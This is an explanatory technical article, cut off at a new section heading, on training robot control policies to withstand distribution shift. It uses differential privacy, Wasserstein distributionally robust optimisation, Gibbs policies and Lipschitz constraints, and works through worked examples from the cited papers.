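# Training robot control policies to withstand distribution shift with differential privacy and Wasserstein robustness

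## Distribution shift in robot control and three meanings of insensitivity

A robot control policy, also called a controller, is a rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does. The rule is often a neural network, and engineers set its parameters by running the robot, usually in simulation, through a limited set of situations. The robot often performs worse when it has to work in situations outside that set. Two bodies of theory, differential privacy and distributionally robust optimisation, offer ways to limit how much the change in situations affects performance.

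Engineers train a policy for a robot arm in simulation on a few hundred mugs, and a household then uses the arm, which has a gripper and an overhead camera, in a kitchen whose mugs have narrower openings. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) uses mugs like these to illustrate the problem, and its definitions apply to most robot tasks. An environment E is everything outside the robot that varies between runs, such as the mug in this example, the scenery for a robot that steers by camera, or the sequence of gusts during a drone's flight. The cost C_E(π) is the number that policy π accumulates over a run in environment E and that training tries to make small. For the gripper, it could be 0 when the arm lifts the mug and 1 when it fails. The expected cost is the average cost over a distribution P of mugs, which in this case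 is the failure rate.

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of environments or data in a robot's training and the distribution in use. A common case is the sim-to-real gap, where the robot is trained in a simulator and used in the physical world. Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, point out that learned controllers usually rely on the training distribution being the same as the distribution in use.

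A shift that looks mild can greatly reduce a policy's performance. In one of Ren and Majumdar's simulated tasks, a pendulum carrying a camera has to swing up and balance using its view of a coloured landmark on a backdrop. Reward is scaled so that a pendulum that hangs still scores 0 and a policy that receives the pendulum's true state scores 1. A policy trained on 200 backdrop images, with no special measures against shift, scored 0.892 on images like those in training. With the same pendulum, camera and task, it scored 0.714 when the landmarks were smaller and 0.359 when they were closer to the centre of the backdrop.

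### Three things a designer can hold stable

Researchers use "robustness" for several different properties, and much confusion about this subject comes from treating them as the same. The example of the mug-grasping arm shows how they differ.

If the camera software places the mug one centimetre to the left of its true position, the designer would like the arm's action to change only a little. Pacelli and Majumdar (2021) study this problem in *Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy*. They compare an "offline" setting, such as a laboratory, where the controller receives the exact state x, with an "online" setting, where it receives only a noisy estimate x̂, and they bound the extra cost that the estimate causes.

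Now suppose someone swaps one mug in the training set for another and trains again from scratch. The designer wants nearly the same policy, because a policy that depends on one mug has probably memorised it. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies training procedures with this kind of stability. Its experiments use image classifiers, such as models that recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, so applying its results to robots means extrapolating.

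Finally, the kitchen can change while the camera and the trained policy stay the same. The designer wants the expected cost to stay low on the new mugs. Ren and Majumdar, and Herceg and Antunes, all aim for this property, the one most people have in mind when they talk about distribution shift.

| What changes | What should change little | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimate during a run | The action | Metric differential privacy |
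| A record in the training data | The trained policy | Training with differential privacy |
| The distribution of environments in use | The expected cost | Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation |

None of these properties guarantees the others. A training procedure may yield almost the same network whichever mug the engineers swap, yet that network may still jerk the arm sideways at a small error in the mug's position. Stable actions and stable costs can even conflict. If a gripper always opens to nine centimetres, estimation errors never change its action, but it fails on every mug ten centimetres wide. A gripper that measures each mug and opens to fit keeps its cost low across kitchens because it keeps changing its action. An argument that begins with stable actions or stable training therefore needs an extra step to support a claim about new kitchens.

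### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure, which DP papers call a mechanism. Write M for the procedure and call two datasets x and y neighbouring if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less any single record can affect the procedure's output. In the training example, a record is one mug, the procedure is the whole training run, and the output is the trained policy.

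A survey technique older than the definition of DP illustrates what ε measures. Each participant tosses a coin before answering an embarrassing yes-or-no question. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully, and if it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. The probability of saying "yes" is then 3/4 for someone whose true answer is yes and 1/4 for someone whose true answer is no. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of saying "no", so the technique satisfies DP with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. A single "yes" reveals little about the person, but the analyst can estimate the true proportion accurately from thousands of participants because the random answers average out.

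When δ is 0, a procedure whose output depends on the data must be randomised to satisfy DP. A deterministic procedure of this kind gives different outputs on some pair of datasets. Changing one record at a time turns the first dataset into the second, and at least one of these changes must alter the output. That change takes the probability of the earlier output from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows. This is why the methods that borrow DP for robots use randomised policies or randomised training.

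*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) ties the amount of noise a procedure needs to the sensitivity of the quantity being released, which is the most that one record can change it. Suppose an engineer wants to publish the average width of 200 mugs, each between 6 and 12 centimetres wide. Swapping one mug can move the average by at most 6/200 = 0.03 centimetres, so noise on the order of 0.03/ε centimetres is enough. With more records, the same protection reduces accuracy less.

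Two further properties make DP convenient for engineering. Post-processing means that anything computed from the output of a private procedure, without using the data again, is at least as private as that output. Composition means that the parameters of private procedures run on the same data add up, so two procedures with parameters (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂) together satisfy DP with ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. In a robot, post-processing applies to whatever the motors and the physics do with an action after the controller has chosen it. Composition applies because the controller reads the state again at every time step.

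### From counting records to measuring distance

A state estimate is not a database, and "differing in one record" has no natural meaning for the position of a mug. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues, in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, supplied the generalisation that robot controllers need. They replace the count of changed records by an arbitrary distance d between inputs and require, for every pair of inputs and every set S of outputs,

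Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^{d(x, x′)} · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

Inputs that lie close together must give nearly the same distribution of outputs, while distant inputs may give very different ones. For example, a phone user may not mind revealing that she is in Paris but may want to hide where in Paris she is. Ordinary DP with δ = 0 is the special case in which d is ε times the Hamming distance, the number of records on which two databases differ.

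For the gripper, let the input be the estimated position of the mug and let d be 0.5 per centimetre. Two estimates one centimetre apart may then change the probability of any action by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65, and estimates four centimetres apart by at most e², about 7.4. Under composition, the exponents add over a run, so an error of one centimetre at each of ten steps can change the probability of a whole sequence of actions by a factor of up to e⁵, about 148. Pacelli and Majumdar use a slightly weaker condition, which has to hold only with probability 1 − γ over the states and estimates that occur. Over a run, they add up both the distances and the failure probabilities γ.

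They also describe metric DP as a kind of Lipschitz continuity, a notion that recurs throughout this subject. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most that its value can change per unit change in its input. Formally, f is L-Lipschitz if

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′.

If the gripper's loss rises by at most 0.1 for each centimetre of change in a mug's width, the loss is Lipschitz in width with constant 0.1 per centimetre. Metric DP places the same kind of bound on the logarithm of the output probabilities.

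### Two distances between distributions

To limit the effect of a changed distribution one needs a measure of how far the distribution has moved. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = sup over events B of |P(B) − Q(B)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) show in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that it also equals the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values between 0 and 1. If the gripper's failure rate is 5% on the training mugs, and the distribution of the kitchen's mugs is within 0.1 of the training distribution in total variation, the failure rate in the kitchen cannot exceed 15%.

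Kulynych and colleagues prove that if a training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, changing one record moves the distribution of the procedure's output by at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) in total variation. For ε = ln 3 and δ = 0, the bound is 2/4 = 0.5, which equals the gap between 3/4 and 1/4 in the coin-tossing survey. A cruder bound, e^ε − 1 + δ, gives 2 for the same case, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1.

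The 1-Wasserstein distance measures something else. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand to carry from each place in one pile to each place in the other, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance carried under the cheapest plan:

W₁(P, Q) = inf over plans of E[d(Z, Z′)],

where Z follows P, Z′ follows Q, and a plan is a joint distribution of the two. The distance d is a choice that the designer makes, for instance the difference in width between two mugs. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the choice matters a great deal, since with the same two distributions a different d can change which plan is cheapest.

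Ren and Majumdar give a small example in which Wasserstein distance and total variation behave differently. Objects differ only in length, which has one of three distributions, uniform on [0, 1], [1, 2] or [2, 3] metres. Moving all the probability in the first distribution one metre to the right produces the second, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at most 1. It is also at least 1, because the average distance moved cannot be smaller than the difference between the average lengths, which is one metre. By the same reasoning, the distance between the first and third distributions is 2. Total variation is 1 for every pair, because some event has probability 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other. The event "shorter than one metre" distinguishes the first distribution from the other two, and "shorter than two metres" distinguishes the second from the third.

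| Uniform distributions on | 1-Wasserstein distance | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] and [1, 2] | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 2] and [2, 3] | 1 | 1 |
| [0, 1] and [2, 3] | 2 | 1 |
| [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1] | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Total variation reaches its maximum once two distributions stop overlapping, and moving them further apart does not change it. Zhu and colleagues make the same criticism of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. If two distributions put all their weight on two different points, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite however close the points are, while the Wasserstein distance is the distance between them.

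The two measures can also rank shifts in opposite orders. Suppose every training mug is exactly 80 millimetres wide. If a new supplier makes them all 82 millimetres wide, total variation is 1 and the Wasserstein distance is only 2 millimetres. If the old supplier stays but one delivered item in a hundred is a barrel 980 millimetres wide, total variation is 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance is 9 millimetres. Total variation is therefore suited to cases where a small fraction of environments could be anything, and Wasserstein distance to cases where every environment is slightly off, which is closer to how a kitchen differs from a simulator.

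### Optimising against a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) turns such a distance into a training objective. The designer specifies an ambiguity set 𝒫, a collection of distributions that the robot could plausibly meet, and looks for the policy whose worst expected cost over the set is smallest. With θ for the policy's parameters, the problem is

minimise over θ the supremum over P ∈ 𝒫 of E_{E∼P}[C_E(π_θ)].

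If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, this is ordinary training. If it contains every distribution on some set of environments, the problem becomes robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst environment and can be very cautious. DRO covers the cases in between. A Wasserstein ambiguity set 𝒫 is the ball of all distributions within Wasserstein distance ρ of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one, which gives each of the M training environments weight 1/M. The radius ρ sets how much shift the policy has to withstand.

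Ren and Majumdar choose a Wasserstein ball because it contains distributions over mugs that are absent from the training data. The usual Kullback–Leibler ball around a training set only reweights the mugs already in it, so it cannot include a mug with a narrower opening than any the engineers collected. A shift of Wasserstein distance ρ can also raise the expected cost by at most ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the cost.

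### Insensitivity has to be weighed against performance

A policy that ignores all its data is perfectly insensitive but useless, and each of the theories has a setting that produces one. In differential privacy, if ε and δ are both 0, a training procedure must have the same output distribution on neighbouring datasets, and hence on all datasets, so the policy learns nothing from the data. Pacelli and Majumdar's controllers are Gibbs policies, which weight each action by a prior and by its cost. A parameter β sets how closely they follow the cost, and as β approaches 0 they revert to the prior, which does not depend on the state. For DRO, Kuhn and colleagues describe a result from finance in which the radius of a Wasserstein ball around past returns grows without limit, and the best portfolio then splits the money equally among all assets, whatever the past returns were.

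DP does not guard against this by itself, because its definition has no term for cost. A gripper that never moves satisfies DP with ε = 0, yet fails on every mug in every kitchen. DRO includes expected cost in its objective, so it would select the motionless gripper only if the ambiguity set were so wide that every policy's worst failure rate was 100%. A designer using DP has to account for performance separately. Pacelli and Majumdar do so by writing the cost under faulty estimates as the cost under perfect estimates plus a gap. A less sensitive controller may have a smaller gap, but its total cost is higher if its cost under perfect estimates rises by more than the gap shrinks.

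### Where the two theories came from

Neither theory was originally developed for robots. Dwork and colleagues introduced DP in 2006 for statistical databases, where a trusted server holds sensitive records and adds noise to its answers to questions about them. Control engineers adopted it mainly to protect privacy, for example by hiding a system's state from an outside observer. Pacelli and Majumdar wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, they were the first to use it to make robot control robust rather than to protect privacy.

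DRO developed in operations research. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early ambiguity sets were defined by a few such moments. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets included some implausible ones. In the 2010s researchers began using balls around the distribution of the observed data, and by 2018 they had methods for Wasserstein balls of distributions over continuous quantities.

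Wasserstein DRO now has many applications in control theory, but the literature on learned robot policies is small and mostly published since 2018. An early example, *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), derives upper bounds on the expected cost of randomised policies in new environments and extends them to a shifted distribution. Herceg and Antunes observe that earlier robotics work of this type measured the shift only with f-divergences, the family that includes total variation and Kullback–Leibler. The resulting penalty for shift was the same for every policy, so it did not steer training towards less sensitive ones.

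## The case for limiting how strongly actions depend on state estimates

A robot's controller usually acts on an estimate of the robot's state, which software computes from camera images, laser scans or joint sensors. The best controller would weigh, at every step, all the states that fit the sensor readings so far, but computing it is infeasible for most robots. Engineers therefore usually design the estimator on its own and then design the controller as if the estimate were exact, an approach called the separation principle. This approach is optimal for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, but most robots are nonlinear, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Pacelli and Majumdar argue that a controller designed this way can react sharply to small errors in the estimate, particularly when the estimator is a neural network that has overfit its training images.

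### The argument from loose coupling

Pacelli and Majumdar model their remedy on human behavior. A fielder catches a ball by watching it and adjusting her running speed to the way it moves across her field of view, without first estimating its speed, its mass or the strength of the wind. Such rules, which cognitive scientists call gaze heuristics, take little computation and avoid most of the quantities that an elaborate planner could get wrong. Pacelli and Majumdar attribute both advantages to limited computation, which makes actions depend only weakly on measurements and so reduces the effect of measurement errors. Economists and cognitive scientists study decisions under limits of this kind as bounded rationality.

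The example supports only part of the argument. The fielder's heuristic ignores unreliable measurements, but it depends strongly on one reliable measurement, the ball's movement across her view. If she reacted weakly to that movement, she would miss the ball. A general limit on information makes actions depend less on the state as a whole, and the cost function determines which parts of the state they still depend on.

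Differential privacy (DP) is used here to measure how strongly actions depend on the state estimate. If replacing the true state with the estimate barely changes the action probabilities, then someone who watches the actions learns little about the state, and for the same reason, an error in the estimate has little effect on the actions. The mathematics is the same as in metric DP, though the aim is not privacy.

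### From a limit on information to the Gibbs policy

Take a single decision. Let H(x, u) be the cost of action u in state x, and let the prior p(u) be a distribution over actions that does not depend on the state, which serves as the robot's default behaviour. The designer looks for a randomised policy q(u | x) with low expected cost that stays close to the prior. Relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the closeness:

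minimise E[H(x, u)] subject to E[D(q(·|x) ‖ p)] ≤ d.

A policy that equals the prior has relative entropy 0 and uses no information about the state. The limit d is thus a budget for information. Moving the constraint into the objective with a multiplier 1/β gives

minimise E[H(x, u)] + (1/β) · E[D(q(·|x) ‖ p)].

The solution takes two lines. For a fixed state, define

g(u | x) = p(u) · e^{−βH(x, u)} / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_u p(u) · e^{−βH(x, u)}.

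Solving this definition for H and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

(1/β) · D(q(·|x) ‖ g(·|x)) − (1/β) · log Z(x).

The second term does not depend on q. The first is never negative and is zero only when q equals g, so the unique solution is g, the Gibbs policy.

The policy reverts to the prior at β = 0, and as β grows without limit it becomes greedy and always takes the action that appears to have the lowest cost. A larger budget d therefore corresponds to a larger β. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the paper's own limiting cases contradict it.) There is no general formula for converting between d and β. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the costs, because doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β. If the prior spreads its weight evenly over many actions, the policy may need a large β before it concentrates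 on a good one.

Differential privacy researchers call the same formula the exponential mechanism. A data holder uses it when they want to publish the best of several options, but the best choice depends on private records. The data holder picks an option at random, and each option's weight rises exponentially with its score. For the robot, the state estimate corresponds to the records, the action to the published option, and the negative cost to the score.

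### How private the policy is

Pacelli and Majumdar write ρ(x, x̂) for the distance between the true state x and the estimate x̂, a use of the letter unrelated to the radius of a Wasserstein ball. Suppose that for every action the cost is l-Lipschitz in the state under this distance. Replacing x by x̂ then changes H(x, u) by at most lρ(x, x̂), which changes the factor e^{−βH} by a factor of at most e^{βlρ}. The normaliser Z is an average of such factors, so it too changes by a factor of at most e^{βlρ}. Together,

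g(u | x) / g(u | x̂) ≤ e^{2βlρ(x, x̂)} for every action u.

The policy therefore satisfies metric DP at level 2βlρ. A designer can lower this level by reducing β or by choosing a cost function that changes more slowly with the state.

Many robot costs fail the Lipschitz condition. With quadratic costs and no limit on thrust, for example, some actions have costs that change arbitrarily fast with the state. Pacelli and Majumdar handle this by fixing a value of l and collecting the actions whose costs are l-Lipschitz into a set U(l). They then prove the inequality with a failure probability of

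γ(l) = 1 − E[1{u ∈ U(l)} · e^{−2βlρ(x, x̂)}],

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A small l leaves out many actions, and a large l shrinks the exponential. Either extreme pushes γ(l) towards 1, so the designer has to look for a value in between.

### The bound on extra cost

Let J_off be the policy's expected cost when it receives the true state and J_on its expected cost when it receives the estimate. Theorem 1 of Pacelli and Majumdar bounds the gap. With probability at least 1 − γ(l),

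J_on − J_off ≤ (1/β) · E[exp(2βlρ(x, x̂) + D(g(·|x) ‖ p))].

An engineer can in principle estimate everything on the right-hand side in a laboratory, where the true state is available for comparison, without running the robot on its own estimates. One team can then improve the estimator and another the controller, as the separation principle allows. But the expectation is taken over the errors the engineer measured, so the resulting figure no longer applies if the robot moves to a room where its camera makes larger errors.

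Over many steps, the controller works backwards from the last one, as in ordinary dynamic programming. The cost H_t(x, u) at step t is the immediate cost plus the expected future cost, and the policy at each step is the Gibbs policy for H_t. By the composition property of differential privacy, the privacy levels sum to Σ 2βl_tρ(x_t, x̂_t) and the failure probabilities sum to Σ γ_t. Theorem 2 has the same form as Theorem 1, but it replaces the single-step terms with these sums and uses the relative entropy between the distributions of whole trajectories under the policy and under the prior.

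### A decision small enough to check by hand

Suppose a robot in state x can take action A, which has loss x, or action B, which has loss 1 − x, and the prior gives each action probability 1/2. The true state is 0.4, but the robot's estimate is 0.6. The greedy policy would pick A if it used the true state, for a loss of 0.40, but it picks B when it uses the estimate, for a loss of 0.60.

At β = 2, the Gibbs policy picks A with probability 0.60 given the true state and 0.40 given the faulty estimate. The error raises its expected cost by 0.04, from about 0.48 to 0.52, compared with an increase of 0.20 for the greedy policy. The Gibbs policy therefore does better than the greedy policy when the estimate is wrong, but worse when it is right.

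Which policy is better depends on how often the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is 0.6 in a quarter of runs and correct in the rest, the average loss is 0.45 for the greedy policy and 0.49 for the Gibbs policy. In this problem, no intermediate β is ever best, because the greedy policy is best when the estimate is right more than half the time and β = 0, which ignores the estimate, is best otherwise.

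The example also tests Theorem 1. Both costs are 1-Lipschitz in x and the error is 0.2, so the privacy level at β = 2 is 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The table compares the true gap with the theorem's bound and with a second bound that follows from DP more directly.

| β | Cost with true state | Cost with estimate | True gap | Bound from Theorem 1 | Bound from total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
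| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 7.6 | 0.19 |
| infinite (greedy) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |

At β = 2, the bound from Theorem 1 is almost 30 times the true gap and exceeds 1, the highest cost any action can have in this problem. An exact estimate would make the true gap zero, but the bound would still be at least 1/β, or 0.5, because the exponent in the theorem is never negative. The bound grows exponentially with the error and with the information that the policy uses. The formula for the failure probability is also loose. It gives γ = 1 − e^{−0.8}, or 0.55, even though the privacy inequality holds with certainty in this example because both costs are 1-Lipschitz everywhere.

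No choice of β brings the theorem's bound below 2e · lρ, about 5.4lρ, for a given error. An elementary argument gives a smaller bound of 2lρ for a greedy policy. Under the estimated state, the greedy action's cost is no higher than that of the action that is best in the true state. Moving from the estimate to the true state changes each action's cost by at most lρ, so the greedy action's true cost exceeds the minimum by at most 2lρ. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to prefer a Gibbs policy to a greedy one in a single decision where every action's cost is l-Lipschitz.

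The last column shows a better bound, derived from the privacy level. At a level of 2βlρ, the action distributions under the true state and the estimate differ by at most tanh(βlρ) in total variation. The gap is therefore at most tanh(βlρ) times the difference between the highest and lowest costs in the true state. This bound is zero when the error is zero and shrinks as β falls, consistent with the argument from loose coupling. However, it requires costs with a finite range, which the quadratic costs common in control do not have.

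The theorem's bound becomes looser over long runs. If the robot faces the same decision ten times with the same error, the exponents sum to at least 8 and the bound is at least e⁸/2, about 1,490, although the total cost of the run cannot exceed 10. The ten failure probabilities sum to 5.5, which is more than 1, so "with probability at least 1 − γ" guarantees nothing. Pacelli and Majumdar list the tightness of the bounds and a tractable way to evaluate them as open problems.

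### What the simulations found

The experiments carry more of the case for Gibbs policies than the theorem does. Pacelli and Majumdar ran three, all in simulation.

In the first, a point robot moves through a unit square to a goal behind a wall with two gaps, a narrow one on the direct route and a wide one on a detour. The cost is the length of the path, or infinity if the robot hits an obstacle. At β = 7 the robot favours the direct route, and at β = 3 it favours the detour. Pacelli and Majumdar count this as a gain in robustness, because the wide gap leaves room for errors in the estimated position.

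That reading is plausible, but the result describes routes, not collision rates under faulty estimates. The detour also has a cause unrelated to sensors. A Gibbs policy reweights random trajectories from the prior, and many more of these pass through a wide gap than through a narrow one. When β is low, the penalty for the detour's extra length is too small to offset this difference.

The other two experiments do include estimation error. A quadrotor that can move only in a vertical plane has 13 steps of 0.3 seconds to reach a hovering position from about one metre to the side and one metre below. Its six-dimensional state consists of two positions, a tilt angle and their rates of change. Its mass and inertia are those of the Crazyflie 2.0, a small commercial drone. At each step the controller receives the state plus Gaussian noise at one of four levels, including zero. At the lowest non-zero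 level, the standard deviation is half a metre in each position and about 18 degrees in tilt, a large error for a manoeuvre of this size.

Pacelli and Majumdar could compute the Gibbs policy exactly for a linearised model of the drone, where it is a linear function of the state with added Gaussian noise. They compared it with the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for linear systems with known states. The Gibbs policy had lower cost than LQR under estimation error, though LQR was best with perfect estimates. The best β fell as the error grew, as expected from the loose-coupling argument.

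The full nonlinear model has no exact solution, so Pacelli and Majumdar used Stein variational model predictive control (SV-MPC) for it. This algorithm approximates the Gibbs distribution with a set of samples and becomes a common form of model predictive control (MPC) as β goes to infinity. Averaged over 100 trials, an intermediate β again beat ordinary MPC when the estimates were faulty, but this time the best β did not fall steadily as the error grew. Pacelli and Majumdar suggest that the approximation in SV-MPC may be responsible, and they leave open whether the relation holds in general.

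The theorem's bound is too loose to have guided the choice of β here. At β = 10, roughly the smallest value in the linear experiment, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an error of one unit at each of 13 steps give an exponent of 260 and a bound above 10^111. The simulated costs are in the hundreds.

### Where the saving comes from

A one-dimensional version of the linear problem shows why an intermediate β can win there when it never does with two actions. Let the state x have mean 0 and variance 1, let the cost of action u be (x − u)², and let the estimate be x plus independent noise of variance σ². The greedy policy sets u equal to the estimate and pays σ² on average. With a standard Gaussian prior, the Gibbs policy does two things. It multiplies the estimate by k = 2β/(1 + 2β), which is less than 1, and it adds random noise of variance 1 − k to the action. Its expected cost is

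(1 − k)² + k²σ² + (1 − k).

The first term is the loss from responding too weakly, the second is the sensor error that reaches the action, and the third is the policy's randomness. For σ² = 1, the best β is 1.5, which gives k = 0.75 and a loss of 0.875, compared with 1 for the greedy policy. The best β falls to 0.5 for σ² = 2 and 0.3 for σ² = 3. The greedy policy is best if σ² is below 0.5.

The improvement comes entirely from the weaker response, and the randomness reduces it. A deterministic controller with k = 0.75 would have a loss of 0.625, and one with k = 0.5, the best value, would have a loss of 0.5. The k = 0.5 controller does what a good estimator would do, since half the noisy reading is the best guess of x when signal and noise have equal variance. In the quadrotor experiment, LQR used a deliberately poor estimator, so the comparison shows that a Gibbs policy can make up for a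 poor estimator, but not whether it would beat LQR with a good one. The method is most attractive when the engineer cannot improve the estimator because its errors have no usable model, as with many neural networks that process images.

### Limiting the slope of the policy directly

If the weaker response does the work, a designer can impose it without randomising. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, train a deterministic policy to imitate an expert while keeping its Lipschitz constant at or below a limit α. They assume that every measurement is off by at most ζ and prove a bound on the cost that such errors add:

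extra cost ≤ (λα / (1 − g)) · [d₁ r α √(1 + α²) ζ + ½ d₂ α² ζ²].

Here λ describes how sharply the cost curves, g is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight, r is the radius of the region in which the robot operates, and d₁ and d₂ depend mainly on the robot's dynamics. Every term contains ζ, so the bound is zero when the measurements are exact. For large errors, it grows with the square of the error, while Pacelli and Majumdar's bound grows exponentially. It also requires more assumptions. The dynamics must be Lipschitz, the cost must be smooth and strongly convex, and the expert must be able to stabilise the system. The learned policy must also stay close enough to the expert that the robot never leaves the region.

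Al Makdah and colleagues found the same conflict between accuracy and insensitivity as in the two-action example. In one simulation, a vehicle followed a reference path, and the expert was an LQR controller with a Lipschitz constant of 0.51. With α = 1, the limit had no effect and the policy copied the expert exactly. With α = 0.1, the policy tracked the path poorly even with exact measurements. When they added measurement errors of up to 0.5, the expert and its exact copy performed worse, while the α = 0.1 policy's performance hardly changed. They found the same pattern for a wheeled robot with nonlinear dynamics, using an expert with a Lipschitz constant of 16.65 and limits of 50 and 0.5.

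A policy whose actions hardly change with the state estimate can still perform poorly, and for some robots it is dangerous. In the system x_{t+1} = 1.5x_t + u_t, for example, the state grows by 50% per step unless the controller corrects it. A policy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 that takes no action at x = 0 can remove at most 0.1 of the state per step, so the state still grows by at least 40% per step however accurate the sensors are. Unstable machines, including drones and walking robots, need actions that respond to the state with at least some minimum strength. Al Makdah and colleagues make the related point that limiting how much the policy's output can change does not by itself keep the whole loop of robot and controller stable.

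Engineers who train humanoid robots have since adopted Lipschitz limits for a more everyday reason, which is to stop the joints from jittering. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, adds the penalty

E[‖∇_s log π(a | s)‖²]

to the training objective, where π(a | s) is the probability density of action a in state s. The slope of log π is the local form of what metric DP limits. The penalty only discourages steep slopes on average over the states that the robot visits in training, whereas DP sets a limit for each pair of inputs.

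For a policy that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a mean action, the penalty is the squared slope of the mean divided by σ². Training can reduce it by flattening the response or adding noise, but only flattening lowered the cost in the one-dimensional example. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint on the policy network's Lipschitz constant and includes tests in simulation and the real world. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work of this kind mainly aimed to reduce oscillation and applied the same limit in every direction. A limit that varied by direction would be closer to the fielder's heuristic of responding strongly to reliable measurements and weakly to the rest.

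*On the Benefits of Inducing Local Lipschitzness* (2021) provides some direct evidence on sensor noise. It applies a local Lipschitz penalty to adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's. Policies trained with the penalty performed significantly better with noisy observations at test time.

### Rewarding randomness

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used family of training methods, also produces Gibbs policies. It trains a policy to maximize reward plus a weighted bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of its actions. If the prior in Pacelli and Majumdar's problem is uniform, minimizing relative entropy is equivalent to maximizing entropy, and the weight on the bonus corresponds to 1/β. These policies might therefore tolerate sensor error.

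The best-known robustness theorem for maximum-entropy policies, from *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), covers changes in the reward and the dynamics but assumes that the policy receives the correct state. For changes in the dynamics, the result also requires training on a modified, pessimistic reward. This reward includes the logarithm of the original reward and, in general, a term that is hard to compute without a model of the dynamics. The guarantee covers a larger set of changes when the policy has higher entropy.

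Their simulations suggest that varied behaviour makes a policy more robust. In one task, a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searches for the most damaging displacement of the hole. Both ordinary and maximum-entropy training succeeded almost always when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. The ordinary policy had learned a single route to the hole, while the maximum-entropy policy used many, some of which still worked after the hole had moved. Adding fixed random noise to an ordinary policy was less effective. In a navigation task, it got the robot past a new obstacle, but only through areas with a high penalty. The maximum-entropy policy kept its randomness low near those areas and raised it elsewhere.

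Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested how entropy in training affects a policy's robustness to sensor noise. They trained 50 policies, ten at each of five entropy levels, to control two simulated chaotic systems from exact observations, and then added Gaussian noise to the observations. On the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection, the relative loss in performance from noise kept falling as entropy increased. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the loss fell up to a threshold level of entropy and then rose.

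Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues also multiplied the norms of each policy network's layers to get an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This bound followed the same pattern as the performance lost to noise. On the Lorenz system it kept falling as entropy increased, and on Kuramoto–Sivashinsky it fell and then rose again at the highest entropy level. The evidence is a correlation on two systems, but it suggests that entropy protects against sensor noise only to the extent that it leads training to a flatter policy.

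## The case for limiting how strongly a trained policy depends on its data

Errors can also reach a robot through its policy's training data. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed log of past runs, often from other people or other controllers. Some runs may come from a miscalibrated camera or an operator with odd habits. A saboteur may have planted others, an attack called data poisoning. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) found that policies trained to imitate an expert's demonstrations are highly vulnerable to such attacks.

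Differential privacy offers a defence against bad records without anyone having to find them. If a few records can barely change the policies that training produces, a few bad ones can do little harm, whether they come from sabotage, a fault or an unlucky sample.

The same limit also applies to good records. Suppose only one demonstration in a thousand shows a mug with a narrow opening. Private training must produce nearly the same policy with or without that demonstration, so the policy can learn little from it. DP cannot distinguish corrupted records from rare, correct ones, and a robot that will encounter unfamiliar objects may need those rare records most.

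### How DP-SGD limits the influence of a record

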